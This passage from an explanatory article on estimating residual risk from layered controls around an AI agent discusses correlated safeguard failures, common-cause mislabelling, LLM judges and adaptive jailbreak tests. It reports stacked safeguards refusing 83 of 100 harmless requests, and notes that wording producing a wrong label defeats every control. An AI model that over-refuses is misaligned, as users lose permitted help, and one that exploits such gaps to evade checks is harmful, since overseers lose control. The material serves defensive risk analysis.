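| Threat | Product | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
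|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected code execution | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Harmful external action | 0.216 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Memory poisoning | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The company estimated the total residual risk at 2.16 points per invoice, but it could be anywhere from 0.24 to 3.20. The upper limit isn't far above the estimate because one control provides most of the protection against each threat.

The error can be far larger when a company relies on many controls. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together, since nine of the techniques then add no protection.

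### Ordinary and skilled attackers

Two controls can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose 80% of attacks come from ordinary attackers and 20% from skilled ones, and each control lets through 5% of the ordinary attacks and 80% of the skilled ones. Each control then lets through 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.80, or 20%, of all attacks. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 4% of attacks will get past both.

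| | Ordinary attacks | Skilled attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Past one control | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Past both controls | 2 | 128 | 130 |

In fact, 13% of attacks get past both controls, more than three times the 4% predicted by multiplying their rates. Skilled attackers send a fifth of all attacks but four-fifths of those that reach the second control. Because this mix is much harder to stop, the second control lets through 65% of it, compared with 20% when tested on the full mix of attacks.

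Adding a third control with the same weaknesses would help very little. About 103 of the 1,000 attacks would still get through, whereas multiplying the three failure rates gives eight. The third control, though rated 0.80, would stop only 21% of the attacks that reach it.

In this example, the controls fail independently within each group. The company could therefore get the right answer by treating ordinary and skilled attacks as separate threat classes, multiplying within each class and then combining the results. This requires tests by skilled attackers and an estimate of their share of attacks. If that share doubled to 40%, the joint failure probability would rise to about 26%.

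### Software versions that fail together

Software engineers encountered this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. If the versions fail on different inputs, comparing their answers will reveal most of the errors. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey of this work, calls independent failure the approach's essential assumption.

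In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed why the assumption can fail even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are simply harder to handle correctly. Define an input's difficulty as the probability that a newly written version fails on it. For two versions written separately in the same way:

Joint failure probability = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The attacker example has the same structure, with skilled attacks as the difficult inputs. The average is 0.20 and the variance is 0.80 × (0.05 − 0.20)² + 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.20)², or 0.09. Adding the variance to the square of the average, 0.04, gives the 13% found by counting. A variance can't be negative, so differences in difficulty can only make such versions fail together more often than the product predicts.

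Knight and Leveson found in a 1986 experiment that the independence assumption failed. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions developed by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so their model replaces the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so versions developed by sufficiently different methods could fail together less often than independence predicts.

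*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated this kind of test on 48 program versions written by AI agents, using different combinations of model, programming language and agent software. Most versions never failed, but on 429 inputs at least two versions failed together. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently. Using a different model or language did not guarantee different mistakes.

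### One wrong label, several missing controls

A wrong label can remove several controls that an attack would otherwise have to beat in turn. The runtime uses labels to decide which controls an action needs, so an outgoing email marked as internal can skip several of them. This is a common cause, meaning a single fault or attacker ability that defeats several controls.

Suppose a wrong label switches off every control for 5% of harmful actions, and the residual exposure ψ is 0.10 for the rest. The actual exposure is:

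0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

However much the company improves its controls, the actual exposure can't fall below 0.05 unless it also improves its labels. A new control that halved ψ to 0.05 would cut the actual exposure by only a third, to about 0.098.

Labels are part of what Tripathi and colleagues call the context, so a wrong one counts towards the first term of their equation 7, the limit on unsafe actions described earlier:

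P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(context wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given the right context)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. This is slightly higher than the exact answer because it applies the 0.10 to all actions instead of only the 95% with correct labels. The formula for ψ covers only the second term, because it multiplies the controls the runtime selects for the action and has no factor for the chance that the runtime mislabels the action.

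Tripathi and colleagues report that their runtime missed 44 of 842 unsafe events (5.2%), and they attribute these misses to context errors. Besides the causes already mentioned, these errors include misclassified documents, incomplete tool descriptions and out-of-date information about published services. Wrong labels may be more common than the 5.2% suggests, because a mislabelled action that another check stopped would not count as a miss.

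The agent's email had a residual exposure of 0.216 at High. If 5% of harmful emails are mislabelled and lose all their controls, exposure rises to about 0.255 and risk rises from 1.30 to 1.53. The risk would exceed the ceiling of 2 if the error rate were above about 15%. An attacker who finds wording that reliably produces the wrong label would face no controls, however highly those controls are rated.

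### Joint failures in AI safeguards

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often AI safeguards fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five checks that decide whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead: a list of 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in the action's text, and four language models acting as judges. The tests included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

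| Checks | Predicted joint misses | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges that each miss 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules, which miss 13.4%, and a judge that misses 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both judges missed the same action almost five times as often as the product predicts, while the joint miss rate for the rules and the judge was very close to the prediction. Yang also calculates an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the checks' typical miss rate. For the two judges this gives ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third as much protection as an independent one would. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

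This doesn't establish that rules and judges fail independently. Yang set a standard for independence in advance, and none of the pairs met it after correction for multiple tests. For one pair, the data fit anything from a moderate tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. None of the tests involved an attacker who adapted to the checks.

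Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attacks, but against two old open models, not agents. They tested seven safeguards meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. One, a separate classifier for prompts and responses, cut the attacks' success rate from 74% to 3% on the less resistant of the two models. That left so few attacks for the other six safeguards to stop that Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested those six without the classifier.

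The researchers first estimated the six-safeguard system's failure rate at 47%, the share of requests on which an attacker had beaten every safeguard in separate tests. When they attacked the assembled system, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. The estimate was low probably because attacks vary from run to run. An attack can fail one of the six separate tests by chance, and the estimate counts that failure as protection.

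Multiplying the six separate success rates would give an even worse estimate, about 14%. Each rate includes the 26% of attacks that fail with no safeguard, so the product counts the model's own resistance six times. Dividing each rate by 74% first, as the formula for effectiveness requires, gives a prediction of a little over 60%. This is close to the measured 57% because five of the six safeguards had almost no effect, so there was little protection to overlap.

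The tests also support Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Some harmful requests were much more likely than others to be answered. Accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation between the six safeguards' failures on one model, but only 34% on the more resistant model. A correlation measured on one model may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

### When controls cover each other's gaps

The product can also make a set of controls look worse than it is. Suppose attacks are split evenly between two kinds. One control lets through 5% of the first kind and 35% of the second, and another control does the reverse. Each lets through 20% overall, so the product predicts that 4% of attacks will get past both. But every attack faces one control that is good at stopping it, so only 0.05 × 0.35, or about 1.8%, get past both.

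The invoice agent's sandbox and clerk could complement each other in this way. Suppose, as before, that a fifth of harmful external actions are scripts contacting the outside world directly, and that the sandbox stops all of these and nothing else. The rest are emails. The clerk stops 70% of the emails but never sees the direct connections. Only the emails that the clerk approves get through, which is 0.80 × 0.30, or 24% of all harmful external actions.

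The company's calculation gives the same figure, but only because it applied the clerk's rating for emails to the whole threat class. The clerk stops 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%, of attacks in the whole class and misses the other 44%. Multiplying the correct ratings for the class would give 0.80 × 0.44, or about 35%, which is too high. Before multiplying, the company needs to know which attacks each rating covers.

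Yang's results show that a different kind of check can add much more than another judge. Each of three groups of three judges missed between 19 and 25 of the 560 actions, counting actions referred to a person as missed. The rules caught 17 to 22 of those misses, whereas a fourth judge caught six at most. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions by itself, still caught two or three of each group's misses.

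For the invoice company, a fixed list of approved bank accounts might therefore add more protection than a second language model reading the same email. But a different kind of check also has to catch enough on its own. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions they hadn't been designed for. A check with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other checks miss, even if it is fully independent of them.

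### Crediting only one control

Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a process-safety technical note on layer of protection analysis, says that when a common cause could make several layers of protection fail together, an analyst should take credit for only one of them. This can be the layer with the highest probability of failure, to be conservative, or the one that has to act first.

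A layer also gets no credit if it depends on whatever started the accident. If an operator's mistake causes the problem, the same operator can't count as a safeguard against it. By this rule, the invoice company shouldn't count a clerk's approval as a safeguard if a fraudster has already persuaded that clerk to request the payment.

The rule can be used without measuring dependence, but it ignores some of the protection the controls provide. In the example with ordinary and skilled attackers, it gives a joint failure probability of 20%, while the true value is 13%. With bypass probabilities of 0.20 and 0.30, the conservative version gives 0.30, although the true joint failure probability can't exceed 0.20 if the ratings are right. The extra margin is useful only if the company doubts the better control's rating.

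The choice of which control to credit can also change what the company works on next. The sandbox let through 20% of malicious scripts, and the script reviewer let through 50%. Crediting only the reviewer would raise the residual risk from scripts from 0.50 to 2.50 points, above the 1.30 from external actions. The company might then spend money on scripts when its emails are the bigger problem. Crediting only the sandbox gives 1.00 point, which is the residual risk in the worst case, when the reviewer catches none of the scripts the sandbox misses.

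In *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis*, Jin also objects to treating layers as either fully independent or worthless. Jin instead uses an event tree to lay out how an accident could unfold and a fault tree to trace how each layer could fail. Solving them together allows a component shared by two layers to appear in both without its failure being counted twice.

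*Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) also uses fault trees, for layers that share only a power supply, a component or a location. It weighs the benefits of sharing some parts against the cost of making the layers fully independent. The invoice company faces a similar choice if one administrator's password is enough to change the sandbox settings, the approval rules and the agent's notes. Separate passwords would be cheap, but a separate server for each control might not be.

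### Adding a common-cause term

For a shared failure that the company can name, it can add one term to the formula:

ψ = c + (1 − c) × ∏ (1 − ε)

Here c is the probability that the common cause defeats every control, and the product applies to the remaining cases. If c is 0.05 and the product is 0.10, the result is 0.145, as in the labelling example.

The bypass probabilities being multiplied must come from tests in which the common cause was absent. If the sandbox's 0.20 and the reviewer's 0.50 already include the 5% of scripts with wrong labels, adding c counts those scripts twice. The bypass probabilities for correctly labelled scripts would then be 0.15 ÷ 0.95 and 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.16 and 0.47, and the total exposure would be about 0.121, not 0.145.

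Estimating c may not require any attacks. A person could check the labels on 200 of the agent's actions. If 10 are wrong and each would switch off all the controls, the estimate of c is 0.05, with a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.09. The actual exposure would then be between about 0.12 and 0.18. This range could still be too low, because an attacker may choose actions that are hard to label.

Reliability engineers often use a ratio called the beta factor instead, which Yang describes as the conditional probability that a common cause also defeats the other layers. If two controls each fail 20% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, c is 0.02 and the joint failure probability is about 0.053, not the 0.04 that multiplying gives. Engineers can estimate the ratio from long records of equipment failures, but agent operators have few comparable records. The term also covers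 only the causes that someone thought to include.

### Testing the controls together

A company can avoid assuming independence by sending the same attacks through the complete system. Dividing the success rate with all the controls on by the rate with all of them off gives ψ directly and accounts for any overlap between the controls.

To find out which controls overlap, testers could repeat the attacks with each combination of controls switched on, but that takes eight runs for three controls and 128 for seven. A method that needs only one run is to have every control check every attack, even after another control has blocked it. The results show which attacks each combination would have missed. This doesn't work if one control changes what the next one receives, for example by removing text from an invoice before the agent reads it. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the same safeguards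 in a different order are a different system, so the company would have to repeat the tests after rearranging its controls.

Testing safeguards together can also reveal refusals of harmless requests that separate tests miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards, tested separately, refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they made the model refuse more often.

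Some improvements to a single control add nothing when the controls are tested together. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule list's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges would have missed. A company that compared only the individual scores would have adopted the new rules without gaining any protection.

Joint failures are hard to measure mainly because they are rare when the controls are good. All five of Yang's checks missed the same action only twice in 560, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.04% to 1.3%. The upper end is 30 times the lower, so a precise rate would require a much larger test.

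The test also has to include the clerk who decides on referred actions. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. That judge's miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right figure for a company depends on how many of the referred actions its clerk would refuse.

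### Modelling the controls as one process

Some controls work only in combination. An alarm that detects a malicious script does nothing unless something stops the script, and an automatic stop does nothing unless an alarm triggers it. Each has zero effectiveness when tested alone, so multiplying the controls predicts that the pair gives no protection.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, avoid this by modelling all the controls together. Their method, FRIESA-K, follows an agent through states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. It uses a Markov model, in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The catastrophic state is absorbing, which means that the agent can't leave it. The method then compares the probability of reaching that state within a chosen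 time:

K = probability of catastrophe without the controls ÷ probability with them

FRIESA-K divides the other risk factors by K, so 1 ÷ K plays the same role as the residual exposure ψ. A K of 5 corresponds to a ψ of 0.20.

In a simplified, invented example of the alarm and automatic stop, a running malicious script has a 10% chance each minute of finishing its theft. With both controls on, there is also a 30% chance each minute that they stop the script, which leaves a 60% chance that it keeps running. Over ten minutes, the probability of theft is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, without the controls and 0.10 × (1 − 0.6^10) ÷ 0.40, or about 0.25, with them. K is therefore about 2.6 and the residual exposure is about 0.38, even though neither control has any effect alone.

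As with deleting old notes, the result depends on the length of time chosen. Over two minutes, the probabilities are 0.19 and 0.16, so K is about 1.2 and the exposure is 0.84. The same controls reduce exposure less here because they have had less time to act.

Karim and colleagues also give a version of K that multiplies together a separate benefit factor for each control. If each factor is 1 ÷ (1 − ε), this version matches Tripathi and colleagues' formula. Karim and colleagues treat it as an approximation, suitable when the controls act on separate steps of an attack and their effects are roughly separable. Controls that overlap or depend on each other have to be modeled together.

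In one example from Karim and colleagues, an agent processes loan documents for a bank. The probability of catastrophe is 0.223 with the controls and K is 1.339, so the probability without them is about 0.30 and the residual exposure is about 0.75. These figures come from assumed rates over 0.75 seconds, which they describe as a short slice of operation. The example demonstrates the method and doesn't measure how well a real bank's controls work.

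FRIESA-K needs much more information than multiplying ratings does. The invoice company has to describe the path an attack would take, choose a time limit, and estimate how quickly the agent moves between states with and without the controls. Karim and colleagues say that these rates need calibration for each field and that their model doesn't capture every kind of dependence. Without measured rates, the company would replace a few guessed ratings with a larger number of guessed rates.
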